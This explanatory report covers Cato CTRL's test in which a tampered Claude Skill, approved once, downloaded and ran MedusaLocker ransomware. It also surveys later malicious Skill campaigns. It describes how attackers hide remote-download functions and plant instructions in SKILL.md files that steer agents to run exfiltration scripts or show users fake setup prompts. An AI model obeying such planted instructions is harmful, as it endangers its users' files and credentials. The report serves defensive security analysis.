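# The Cato CTRL test that made a Claude Skill install MedusaLocker ransomware

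## How Claude Skills run and what Cato CTRL tested

On 2 December 2025, Cato CTRL, the threat research unit of network security company Cato Networks, reported that a slightly altered copy of an Anthropic Skill had downloaded ransomware and encrypted the files on a test machine. A Skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that Anthropic's AI model Claude loads to do a particular task. A user had approved the Skill before it ran and saw no further prompt when the download began.

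Researcher Inga Cherny demonstrated the attack in a controlled test environment, with no victims. The main account is her own report, *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025), which describes a working attack from start to finish. The attack did not need a programming error in Claude because it relied on things that Skills do by design, and Anthropic replied to her that Skills are supposed to run code. Most of the result therefore follows from how Skills load and where they run.

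### What a Skill contains and how it loads

Anthropic launched Skills on 16 October 2025. The programmer Simon Willison tried them that day and described the design as very simple in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* (Willison, 2025). A Skill requires only one file, a text file called SKILL.md, in which its author explains what the Skill does and how Claude should use it. The author can also include reference documents, templates, images and scripts, which are program files that Claude can run.

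Claude loads the contents of a Skill's folder in three stages, according to *Agent Skills*, Anthropic's documentation for the format.

1. At the start of a session Claude receives the name and description of every installed Skill. This takes about 100 tokens per Skill (a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word), so a user can install a great many.
2. When a request matches one of the descriptions, Claude opens that Skill's SKILL.md and reads the instructions, which normally come to less than 5,000 tokens.
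3. Claude opens the other files in the folder only if the task calls for them.

Claude handles documents and scripts differently at the third stage. When Claude opens a reference document, the text joins its context, the material the model has in view while it works. When Claude uses a bundled script, it runs the script with a command and receives only what the script prints. Anthropic says the script's code "never enters context". In Anthropic's example, a script checks a form, and Claude sees the message "Validation passed" but none of the code that produced it. The same rule appears in the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on the user's own computer. There, *Extend Claude with skills* shows a sample folder with the script labelled "executed, not loaded".

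The reasons for this are cost and reliability. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) points out that having a language model sort a list token by token is far more expensive than running a sorting program, and that a program gives the same result every time. One of Anthropic's Skills includes a script that extracts the fields from a PDF form, and Claude can run it without loading the script or the PDF into its context window. An author can also bundle as much material as they like, since files Claude never opens take up no space in that window.

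These design choices are sensible, but they also mean that Claude can run a program it has never read. This hardly matters when the user or a colleague wrote the script, but if a stranger wrote it, Claude adds no check of its own unless it happens to open the file first.

### Where the code runs

How much harm a bad script can do depends on which product runs it. Anthropic gives Skills different surroundings in each.

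| Product | Where a Skill's code runs | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, through which developers build Claude into their own software | A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach | None |
| claude.ai, the chat website and apps | A virtual machine separate from the user's computer | Full, partial or none, depending on user and administrator settings |
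| Claude Code | The user's own computer | The same as any other program on that computer |

Cherny's method needs a download, so on the API it would fail at that step. On claude.ai the download could succeed under permissive settings, but the payload (the harmful program that an attack delivers) would then be in a virtual machine, with whatever files the user had added to the conversation. In Claude Code, unless the user sets up a sandbox, the script has the user's internet connection and runs on the computer that holds the user's documents. The local computer is the setting that matters here because ransomware works by locking files that somebody needs back, and for most people those are on their own machine or on drives it can reach.

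Cherny almost certainly also used Claude Code. She does not name the product, but she writes that a Skill's code effectively has "the privileges of a local process", with access to files and the network, which fits Claude Code and neither of the other two products. The news site Axios, which first reported the story, also described Skills as plug-ins that automate tasks in Claude Code.

A reader of Anthropic's documentation at the time might have missed that network access differs between products. In a copy from 21 October 2025, nine days before Cherny contacted the company, Anthropic listed "no network access" among the constraints on Skills and made no exception for Claude Code. That constraint applied to the container in which the API runs code, not to Claude Code. In the September 2026 copy, Anthropic describes the three products separately and lists full network access for Claude Code.

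### MedusaLocker

Cherny chose a real payload, the MedusaLocker ransomware, which criminals had used for years. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a *#StopRansomware* advisory on it in June 2022, jointly with the FBI and the US Treasury. MedusaLocker encrypts a victim's files and leaves a note in each affected folder with instructions for paying in Bitcoin. It also deletes local backups, which makes it harder to recover the files without the attackers' key. The agencies believe its developers lease it to affiliates who carry out the attacks. The affiliate seems to keep 55 to 60 per cent of the ransom, and the developer takes the rest.

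MedusaLocker usually gets in through poorly secured remote desktop connections and phishing emails. A Skill would be a new way to deliver this old ransomware. Cherny made a similar point to Axios, comparing AI assistants to PowerShell, a standard Microsoft administration tool that attackers learned to use for delivering malware.

MedusaLocker is easy to confuse with Medusa, a ransomware operation that investigators first identified in 2021. CISA's 2025 *#StopRansomware* advisory on Medusa cites the FBI's finding that the two are unrelated. The large victim counts in recent news, including the more than 500 in *Medusa Ransomware Hits 500-Plus Victims* (Abdullahi, 2026), are for Medusa and are not relevant to Cato's test.

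### The test, step by step

Cherny began with a copy of GIF Creator, an open-source Skill that Anthropic publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub. It makes short animated images from a user's description. She added one helper function, a small named block of code that the rest of a program can call. The function fetched a script from an outside address and ran it, though its name and position suggested that it tidied up the image after saving, as many legitimate image tools do.

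The change took little expertise. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* reports that Cherny asked Claude Code where in the Skill to make the change. "Anyone can do it, you don't even have to write the code," she told the site. Axios does not report what Cherny told Claude Code about the purpose of the change, so the episode is not evidence that the model knowingly helped to build an attack.

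Claude showed the user an approval prompt, a request for permission to run a Skill or command, and the user accepted. Claude also displayed what Cherny calls the main Skill script, which looked legitimate. When the Skill ran, the helper function contacted the outside address, downloaded the code there and started it. The user saw no second prompt because the Skill already had permission to run.

Cherny first describes this as a general way to run outside code, then repeats it with MedusaLocker. The ransomware fully encrypted the files. She reports that there were no further prompts, logs or warnings.

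The attack works because the ransomware is downloaded only after the user approves the Skill. At the time of approval, the folder on the computer contained no ransomware. It contained a short function that would download whatever was at an outside address, and whoever controlled that address could decide later what to put there. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation in October that even a trustworthy Skill can become unsafe if the outside material it depends on changes.

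Cherny reported this to Anthropic on 30 October, two weeks after the launch, and supplied a reproducible demonstration and the ransomware example. Cato published its findings on 2 December. On 18 December, Anthropic released the Skill format as an open standard so that other companies' agents could load the same folders.

### How far the result reaches

The test shows that an approved Skill can bring in outside ransomware that encrypts files without anything further appearing on the user's screen. Some of the coverage could suggest that it showed more. Nobody tampered with the GIF Creator that Anthropic publishes, so Cherny's altered copy posed no danger to people who installed the original. Cato reported no victims. The test also began with the altered Skill already in place, so it didn't require persuading a stranger to install it.

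A real attacker would have to succeed at that last step. Cherny argues that this would be easy, because people share Skills through public repositories and social media posts that promise instant productivity, and one convincing description could spread a malicious copy widely. This would be a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or components they obtain from others. That was a forecast in December 2025, but criminals have since used Skills for another agent, OpenClaw, in this way. Pogorelec (2026) reports more than 575 malicious ones in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

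Cato's post omits several details that would help a reader judge the test. Cherny does not name the operating system. All the MedusaLocker behaviour that CISA describes is on Windows, which suggests, but does not prove, that the test ran on Windows. She also does not give the Claude model version or the number of runs. Both would matter if Claude's own reading of the code affected the result, since a model can respond differently to the same material from one run to the next.

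A bigger gap is that Cato did not report whether the test machine's antivirus protection was on. MedusaLocker was a known strain, and recognising known strains is the basic job of security software. If protection was off, an ordinary office computer with it on might have stopped the payload at the last step. If protection was on and failed, the result is more alarming than Cato made it sound. That is plausible, because MedusaLocker tries to shut such software down, according to CISA.

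Cherny stresses that the attack worked even in "strict mode", Claude's strictest security mode, in which Claude asks the user to review new code that it generates. She does not define the term, and Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation lists no mode of that name. The closest match is Manual mode, which stops for approval before most commands and file changes. Manual mode used to be the standard starting mode, but interactive sessions now normally start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions before they run and by default blocks attempts to download and execute code. Cherny's test came before that change, so it does not show whether the reviewing model would detect a download that starts inside an approved Skill.

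Two figures in the post did not come from the test: Anthropic's 300,000 business customers and the $5.08 million average cost of a ransomware incident in IBM's 2025 report on data breaches. Cherny uses them to argue that a single employee's approval could lead to a multimillion-dollar loss. Perhaps it could, but she reports encryption in a test environment, not the spread between machines that tends to turn an infection into a company-wide crisis. Cato Networks also sells a product feature that watches for this risk, documented in its manual *Monitoring Skills Used by Claude Coding Agents*. That commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the post's framing, but hardly a reason to doubt that the attack ran.

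### What Claude and the user could see

Cherny's account of what Claude reviewed does not fit easily with Anthropic's documentation. She writes that Claude "displayed and approved only the main Skill script", and Axios reports that Claude reviewed the visible code inside the Skill before running it. But according to Anthropic, Claude can run a bundled script without loading the script's code into its context. That description was already in the October 2025 documentation, so a later redesign does not explain the difference.

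The two accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic describes what happens when Claude runs a script, but Claude can also open the same file as text beforehand. Anthropic's engineers advise Skill authors to make clear whether Claude should run a script or read it as reference.

Willison's launch-day trial suggests another explanation. When he used Anthropic's GIF Skill, apparently the one Cherny later copied, Claude wrote a new script that called ready-made code in the Skill's folder. A user asked to approve such a script would see the new lines but not the existing code they call. This would fit Cherny's statement that strict mode shows users the code Claude generates. It is an inference, because Willison was using claude.ai, and Cherny does not make clear whether her "main Skill script" was a file from the folder or something Claude had just written.

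The difference affects how well hidden the attack was. If the added function was visible, Claude and the user could both see an instruction to fetch and run outside code, and both let it through because it looked routine. If it was in a file that Claude never opened, neither had the chance to object. Cherny's phrase "hidden helpers" could describe either case. In both cases, the ransomware itself was hidden because it was not yet on the computer. Someone who read every file in the folder before approving could have found the download instruction, but not what it would deliver.

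## Cato and Anthropic on what a user's approval covers

Cherny and Anthropic agree about what happened in the test but disagree about whether the user consented to it. Anthropic holds that someone who approves a Skill has agreed to run its code, whatever that code turns out to do, while Cherny holds that the user agreed only to what was on the screen.

### The consent gap

Cherny accepts that running code is integral to Skills, but she objects to how much a single approval covers. She writes that once a user has approved a Skill, it can read and change files, download and run more code, and open outbound connections, all without another prompt. She uses the term "consent gap" for the difference between what a user sees and approves and what then runs.

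The GIF Creator is a good example because its job is so small. A user who wants an animated image has a fairly clear idea that they are agreeing to let the Skill make a picture and save it. The same click also allowed the Skill to encrypt every document on the computer, which is far beyond that task.

Cherny's comparison with PowerShell, made to Axios, supports this argument. Cherny concedes by it that an attacker needs no bug. But the comparison also shows that a tool can work as intended and still need controls, so "it is supposed to run code" does not settle the matter. Cherny asks for separate prompts for sensitive actions, a clearer view of what a Skill does, and monitoring while it runs.

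In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave her phrase a formal definition. They write *A* for everything the agent can do on a machine, including changing files, using the network and starting other programs. They write *D* for the actions a Skill declares in its description and in some optional fields at the top of SKILL.md. The user consents to *D*, plus whatever they read in SKILL.md, but the Skill gets *A*. The consent gap is everything in *A* that is not in *D*.

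According to Li and colleagues, three things make the gap worse. The approval carries over into later sessions, covers every action whether or not it can be undone, and survives changes to the Skill because it is tied to the Skill's identity rather than to a specific version of its files. An author could therefore publish a harmless Skill, wait for people to approve it, and then change it.

Cherny's test supports only part of this. She reports one approval and what ran under it. She calls the permissions persistent but does not describe a second session or an edit to the Skill's files after approval. Li and colleagues worked from published documents and cite Cato for the idea, so their paper analyzes the design and is not a second test.

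OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, which lasted from 2023 to 2024, show that a narrower design is possible. They could perform only the operations on a declared list, and their code ran on the plugin maker's servers. But writing a plugin took programming expertise, and few developers or users adopted them. A Skill's author can also list the tools the Skill needs, but the Skills standard does not require products to enforce the list. Claude Code uses the list when authorising tools, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

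### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told Cherny that Skills are meant to execute code and that it asks users before a Skill runs, with the warning "Claude may use instructions, code, or files from this Skill." It added, "It is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills." When Axios asked for comment, the company repeated the reply.

Anthropic has a better case than those sentences make. Someone who installs a PDF reader also approves it once, and generally doesn't have to approve it again each time the program opens a file or contacts a server. A malicious PDF reader could do everything that Cherny's added function did. If a Skill is software, then persuading someone to install a malicious one is a very old kind of attack, and Claude has added little to the danger. Axios similarly observed that malicious code in third-party tools is nothing new. Cato Networks (2026) has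 since presented the test as part of a new class of risk. That seems fair as a description of how the code runs, through an AI assistant acting on the user's behalf, but less fair as a description of how the user is persuaded to install it.

Anthropic had also put its position in writing before Cherny got in touch. In its documentation as of 21 October 2025, it told users to treat installing a Skill like installing software, and strongly recommended using only Skills they had written themselves or obtained from Anthropic. If they had to use another, it told them to check every file, including scripts and images, for things like unexpected network calls. It warned that Skills that fetch material from outside addresses were particularly risky. Its launch post contained similar advice. A user who followed this advice and could read code had a fair chance of finding Cherny's function.

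Cato's advice is similar. Cherny tells users to treat Skills as executables, use only trusted sources, and run Claude Code in a sandbox or virtual machine with limited permissions. The independent researcher Lukasz Olejnik also argues that people should treat any Skill with access to files, the network or the command line as executable code. He writes that permissions limit the damage a Skill can do, but not what its author intends. He also expects disguised code to get past a quick read, which is a problem for any advice that depends on reading.

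Cato and Anthropic largely agree on what a careful user should do. They disagree about less careful users, and their dispute conflates three questions: whether Cato's test revealed a software vulnerability, whether the warning is informative, and who should be responsible for checking a Skill.

### Whether this is a vulnerability

The user in Cato's test approved the Skill, and approved Skills are allowed to run code. Cato therefore did not find a vulnerability in the usual sense, meaning a flaw that lets someone do what a product's own rules forbid.

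Few outsiders have commented directly on Cato's test. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adopted the term "consent gap" in June 2026 and pointed out that most deployments don't set separate permissions for each Skill. Outsiders have argued in more depth about a similar case that the security company Adversa AI published in May 2026.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* concerns the prompt in which Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a project folder. A project's settings can start helper programs on a developer's computer as soon as they accept. Anthropic declined the report. It said that developers who accept the prompt consent to the project's full configuration, so the trust boundary is working as designed whatever runs afterwards. It did fix a flaw in October 2025 that let such programs start before the prompt appeared, and another in March 2026 that let a project's settings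 skip the prompt.

Anthropic, then, treats code execution as a vulnerability if it happens before the user consents but not after, and Cherny's ransomware ran after. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may make this distinction. VentureBeat was more critical. It listed other reports from the same spring that Anthropic had called out of scope or expected behaviour, and said the company keeps treating the user's trust decision as the security boundary.

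The rule is at least consistent, and researchers can use it to predict what Anthropic will fix. But it makes the approval prompt the only safeguard protecting the user's files from a stranger's code, so the prompt needs to be good.

### Whether the warning is informative

Anthropic's warning is accurate and includes the word "code", but it is generic. It doesn't mention the network, files elsewhere on the computer, or code downloaded later, all of which Cherny's user would have needed to know about.

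Adversa AI makes the same complaint about the folder prompt. An older version of Claude Code warned that a project's settings could run code, and offered to open the folder with the helper programs turned off. From version 2.1, Claude Code asks only whether the user created the project or trusts it, and describes in general terms what Claude will be able to do there. Google's Gemini CLI lists the helper programs by name, so a more informative prompt is practical. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, both sides accept where the boundary is but disagree over whether developers learn enough before crossing it. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* doubts that uninformed consent is legally consent, but offers no legal analysis.

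The problem extends beyond Anthropic's wording. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that how users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. Prompts typically show a command but not its effects on files. A short command that starts a script therefore looks routine even though approving it authorises everything in the script, which is very close to what happened in Cato's test.

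Cato has the stronger argument here. An approval prompt could have shown the user the instruction to download and run something, even though it could not have shown the ransomware itself. Seeing that instruction would have given the user a reason to ask why a GIF maker needed it. It would not have proved that the Skill was malicious, since many legitimate programs download parts of themselves.

### Who should check, and what "trusted" means

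Anthropic says the user should check that a Skill is "trusted", so its answer depends largely on what that word means. This is hard to judge in Cherny's test because Anthropic itself wrote nearly all of the altered GIF Creator Skill.

Taken literally, the October 2025 rule gives the right result. A user who got the altered copy from a forum had neither written it nor obtained it from Anthropic, so they should have treated it as untrusted. But people are likely to judge a Skill by who made it, and Anthropic made all but one function of this one. They would need to ask where their copy came from.

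Claude would not have helped the user notice that the Skill had been changed. Li and colleagues point out that the software running a Skill does not check the origin of its files against the version the user approved, and that no marketplace ties a published Skill to a verified identity. The user could have downloaded the GIF Creator again from Anthropic's GitHub page, or compared the two copies file by file, but would have had no reason to unless they were already suspicious.

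A literal reading also rules out a Skill from a colleague or a well-known company. Few people could follow that for long, and Anthropic probably didn't want them to, since it said in its launch post that it hoped organisations and individuals would use Skills to share their ways of working. Users who accept Skills from other people have to audit the files, which requires someone who can read code, yet one attraction of Skills is that people can write them without programming expertise. Each new user of a popular Skill would also have to repeat the same audit.

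Anthropic has a fair point, because it cannot vouch for a folder it has never seen, and only the user knows where they got it. But Anthropic writes the prompt and decides what the user sees in it. It also later introduced Skill scanning, which suggests that it does not regard checking Skills as the user's job alone.

### How people treat approval prompts

Both positions depend on how users respond to approval prompts. Anthropic relies on users to think before they approve a Skill, and Cato wants to give them more occasions to do so. There was little public data on how users respond in December 2025, and most of what has appeared since is discouraging.

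In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate proves neither carelessness nor trust. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the right answer is usually yes, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to get work finished. Users' responses to plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before it starts, are more telling. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, so they evidently read them, although some rejections will have nothing to do with safety and will only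 mean that the user would do the job differently.

Many users have also set Claude Code to show fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking them, and many of those rules cover any program in a common scripting language. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. With either setting, a Skill's bundled script might run without even the one approval that Cherny's user gave.

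Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) stopped it. About 17 per cent stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

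Anthropic published these results to justify changing how Claude Code handles approvals, so it had an interest in manual review looking poor. The testers also worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful. Still, 13.6 per cent is so low that neither factor is likely to fully explain it.

An independent survey supports this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, about four fifths of whom used Claude Code. Of these developers, 64 per cent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The most common kind, at 36 per cent, was access to the internet or outside tools. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close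 review.

Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who were not aware of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported, come from a sample that was not meant to be representative, and cannot show causation. They do give reason to doubt that warnings in the documentation will change what users approve.

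None of this reproduces Cato's test, because Anthropic's testers were shown a dangerous command and could have stopped it by reading it properly. Cherny's user saw a prompt for a GIF maker and a script that looked legitimate, and could have read every word on the screen and still approved. So few people stop a visible danger that it is hard to expect more of them when the danger is hidden. However, people may review a new Skill more carefully than one in a long run of commands, much as they do with plans. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor the survey measured that.

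### Whether more prompts would help

The same data count against Cato's remedy, at least in its simplest form. If users pay less attention as prompts accumulate, asking before every download and file change would make them less careful with each one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between fatigue and security, in which letting users choose "always allow" reduces interruptions but widens what the agent can do without their noticing.

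Asking the user to approve the download in Cato's test would also pose a technical difficulty. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the prompts in Manual mode cover actions that Claude takes. The download came from a program that was already running, so something would have to monitor that program to prompt the user at that point.

*SkillGuard* (2026), a research proposal, includes prompts of roughly the kind Cherny wants. The user could allow a high-stakes action once, allow it for the session, or refuse it. Allowing it for the session would stop repeat prompts for the same action within the same limits, without giving the Skill any wider access. But the evaluation didn't test the prompts on real users, so it doesn't show how well people would answer them.

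A few informative prompts seem more promising than many routine ones. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. A rare message that a GIF maker is trying to download and run a program might get the sort of attention that plans get, though nobody has tested this on a Skill like Cherny's.

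Anthropic chose to rely less on the user by making automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. It has since extended the default to more users. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Cato's test under the new default.

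## Malicious Skills found in public collections since the test

Attackers were uploading malicious Skills to a public marketplace within two months of Cato's post. Some of the malicious Skills researchers have found since are, like Cherny's, altered copies of popular ones. Many download harmful code after installation. The usual payload steals passwords and other credentials. The main studies report no Skill that delivered ransomware to a victim.

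### How a Skill reaches its users

Anyone can publish a Skill by putting its folder in a public GitHub repository. Other people find it through search, social media or a Skill marketplace, which is a public site or registry where users install Skills written by others. Two large marketplaces, skillsmp.com and skills.rest, index Skills already on GitHub and do not vet them. Authors upload Skills to ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. In February 2026, publishing there required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, according to Snyk (2026), which sells security scanning.

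Cherny's test did not show whether a stranger's Skill could spread. The security company AIR tested this in June 2026 with a harmless Skill. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how AIR got the Skill into popular marketplaces, advertised it, and later changed the material behind a link in it. AIR says the Skill reached 26,000 agents, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). AIR has products to sell and may have reason to exaggerate, but even a much smaller number would support Cherny's forecast.

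An agent can also lead its user to a malicious Skill. Island's *AgentBaiting* describes a campaign of fake Skills and other add-ons on GitHub and in public registries. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found malicious repositories from the campaign without anyone giving them a link.

Attackers have long used many of these methods on npm and PyPI, the public registries from which programmers install JavaScript and Python code. They give packages names that resemble popular ones and hide harmful steps in installation scripts. Snyk found both methods on ClawHub, where the harmful steps were in written setup instructions instead of installation scripts.

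Those written instructions are the main novelty. An ordinary package's documentation has no effect unless a person acts on it, but an agent reads a Skill's documentation to follow it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found that 84.2 per cent of the harmful elements they catalogued were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5 per cent were in program code. In a campaign that Trend Micro analysed, SKILL.md contained instructions for the agent to present a fake setup requirement to the user, and a dialog box then prompted for the user's password.

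### How many Skills are malicious

The security company Koi audited all 2,857 Skills on ClawHub in early February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 per cent. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign, which Koi also calls ClawHavoc. The Skills had professional-looking documentation and were presented as tools for things like cryptocurrency tracking or YouTube summaries. Each included instructions to install an extra program first, and that program was the malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. On Windows it was a trojan, a harmful program posing as a useful one, that could record keystrokes.

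By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious Skills on ClawHub, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 Skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8 per cent. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent platforms, cites later reporting that put the total at 1,184 malicious Skills.

Snyk scanned 3,984 Skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skills.sh, as of 5 February. Its reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in 76 of them, or 1.9 per cent. Snyk found security flaws of any kind, including passwords that authors had left in by accident, in 1,467 Skills, although its headline calls all of these "malicious payloads".

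In January 2026, Liu and colleagues, a group of university researchers, collected 98,380 Skills from skillsmp.com and skills.rest. They searched the files for suspicious patterns, used a language model to read the instructions, and flagged 4,287 Skills. When they ran those in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the collection. The marketplaces later removed all 157.

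The antivirus company ESET has since examined about 900,000 Skills and classed more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

| Count | Collection | Skills examined | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | ClawHub | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 8% |
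| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | ClawHub and skills.sh | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | skillsmp.com and skills.rest | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| ESET, first half of 2026, via Expert Insights | Not specified | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |

ClawHavoc accounts for most of the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Without its 335 Skills, Koi would have found 6 malicious Skills among 2,522, or 0.24 per cent, which is close to the rate Liu and colleagues found elsewhere. Koi's 12 per cent mainly reflects how often one group uploaded to one marketplace. Liu and colleagues did not include ClawHub and collected their data in the month the campaign began. OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* dates a first batch of 28 Skills to 27–29 January.

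The standard of proof differs too. Snyk examined ClawHub at almost the same time as Koi but reviewed only hundreds of Skills by hand, so there were probably more than 76 malicious ones. Snyk also counted a Skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name, which raises its figure. OpenSourceMalware counted 386 malicious Skills on ClawHub.

Liu and colleagues confirmed a Skill as malicious only if they saw it misbehave during a run of at most 60 seconds. They later checked a tenth of the flagged Skills that they had not confirmed. Of these, 93.2 per cent contained triggers that had not fired during the run, and 1.9 per cent were attacks they had missed. If every one of those triggers led to something harmful, the true rate would be around 4 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, because code that waits for a condition is not necessarily malicious, but the confirmed rate of 0.16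 per cent is clearly a minimum.

These rates don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious Skill, because people do not pick Skills at random. Snyk's detectors for malicious code found nothing in the top 100 Skills on skills.sh, partly because Snyk had tuned them to avoid false alarms on widely used Skills. It is still plausible that most malicious uploads go unused, and attackers would have reason to copy the Skills that people do use.

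### Downloading code after installation

Liu and colleagues most often found the technique Cherny used, running code fetched from outside. It accounted for 159 of the 632 instances they recorded (25.2 per cent). One Skill can contain several instances of several techniques, and 118 of the 157 Skills (75 per cent) used this one.

One publisher had a large effect on that figure. It produced 85 of the 157 malicious Skills from a template, each disguised as a tool for a different brand. All 85 installed code from an outside server and contained the same reassurances, including "Your credentials, your choice". A little under half of the other 72 ran remote scripts.

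Liu and colleagues also found that 115 of the 157 malicious Skills they confirmed did something a reader could not have inferred from the documentation. Most of them therefore had Cherny's consent gap.

Koi found a pair of Skills outside the ClawHavoc campaign that most closely match the Cato CTRL test in method. They offered a working search tool for Polymarket, a betting site. Using the Skill normally triggered an instruction in the middle of the working code, which contacted an outside server and ran whatever came back. When Koi contacted the server, it returned code that would give the attacker direct control of the user's computer.

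Liu and colleagues found a Skill that resembles Cherny's in a different way, as it was an altered copy of a legitimate one. Somebody had added three lines to the instructions of a Skill for making PowerPoint files, leaving 98.3 per cent of the text the same. The added lines told the agent to run a supposed backup script, which secretly uploaded the user's files. The script was already in the folder, so the Skill did not need to download it later. The Skill was listed as "Full Upload Injected PPTX", a name that gives away the attack, so it may have been someone's experiment. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* reports that some of the behaviour of a group of "debugging helper" Skills also looked like laboratory testing, but those Skills downloaded scripts that installed a cryptocurrency miner and stole the keys that developers use to log in to other machines.

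### Skills that become malicious later

Attackers can also change a Skill after publishing it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that the security company Zenity had found dozens of Skills that attackers cloned from existing ones and later modified by adding code to steal credentials. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* had identified this danger, since approvals remain valid after a Skill's files change.

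One family of these Skills had 1.7 million downloads. This is not a count of victims, because a download may be automatic or repeated, and anyone who downloaded a clone before the attackers changed it got a harmless version, at least until they updated it. Zenity (2026) presented the research at the Black Hat security conference and launched its own tool for checking Skills in the same announcement.

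VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files for malware, had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw Skills by 2 February, according to its *From Automation to Infection* (2026). Its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) analysed 35,878 submitted Skills. People often submit files because they already suspect them, so the proportion of malicious Skills in that sample would not apply to the marketplaces.

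### The TrojanPony campaign

On 26 November 2026, AIR reported a campaign it calls TrojanPony, the closest parallel to Cato's test as a whole. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes AIR's findings in detail. Since July an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular Skills and plugins for coding agents, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills. The originals were unaffected. Zahn points out in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the copies worked like the originals apart from the payload.

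The copies included a program file that ran when the user installed the Skill or, in some versions, each time they used it. It weakened the computer's antivirus protection and installed a trojan called MopsStealer. The trojan survived restarts and downloaded further modules, including one that stole passwords and access tokens. TrojanPony's makers evidently expected to encounter antivirus protection, which may not have been on in Cherny's test.

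In one respect the campaign was easier to spot than Cherny's added function, because a TrojanPony folder contained Windows program files that the original did not need. A user who followed Anthropic's advice to inspect every file could have noticed them without knowing how to read code.

AIR found 487 public repositories still carrying the malware on 26 November. Not all of them held Skills. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) gives the breakdown:

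- 413 were surviving forks, or copies on GitHub, of the malicious Skills.
- 51 related to a fake PC version of the game Grand Theft Auto VI.
- 20 were legitimate repositories that the attacker had hijacked.
- 3 were fake AI desktop apps.

Many copies remained on GitHub even though the attacker's original account was gone. Five of the malicious repositories had a total of 2,482 stars, which users give to projects they like, and the researchers suspect that someone inflated the number. One malicious Skill was still on skills.sh on 29 November, marked as having passed three security scans.

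### How these cases compare with Cato's test

| Case | Altered copy of an existing Skill? | Did harmful code arrive later? | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cato's test | Yes | Yes, when the Skill ran | Ransomware |
| ClawHavoc | Mostly new Skills with appealing names | Yes, when the user followed the setup instructions | Password stealers |
| Polymarket Skills that Koi found | Not established | Yes, when the Skill ran | Remote control of the computer |
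| 85 brand imitations that Liu and colleagues found | No, built from one template | Yes, from an outside server | Credential theft |
| PowerPoint Skill that Liu and colleagues found | Yes | No, the script was in the folder | Theft of the user's files |
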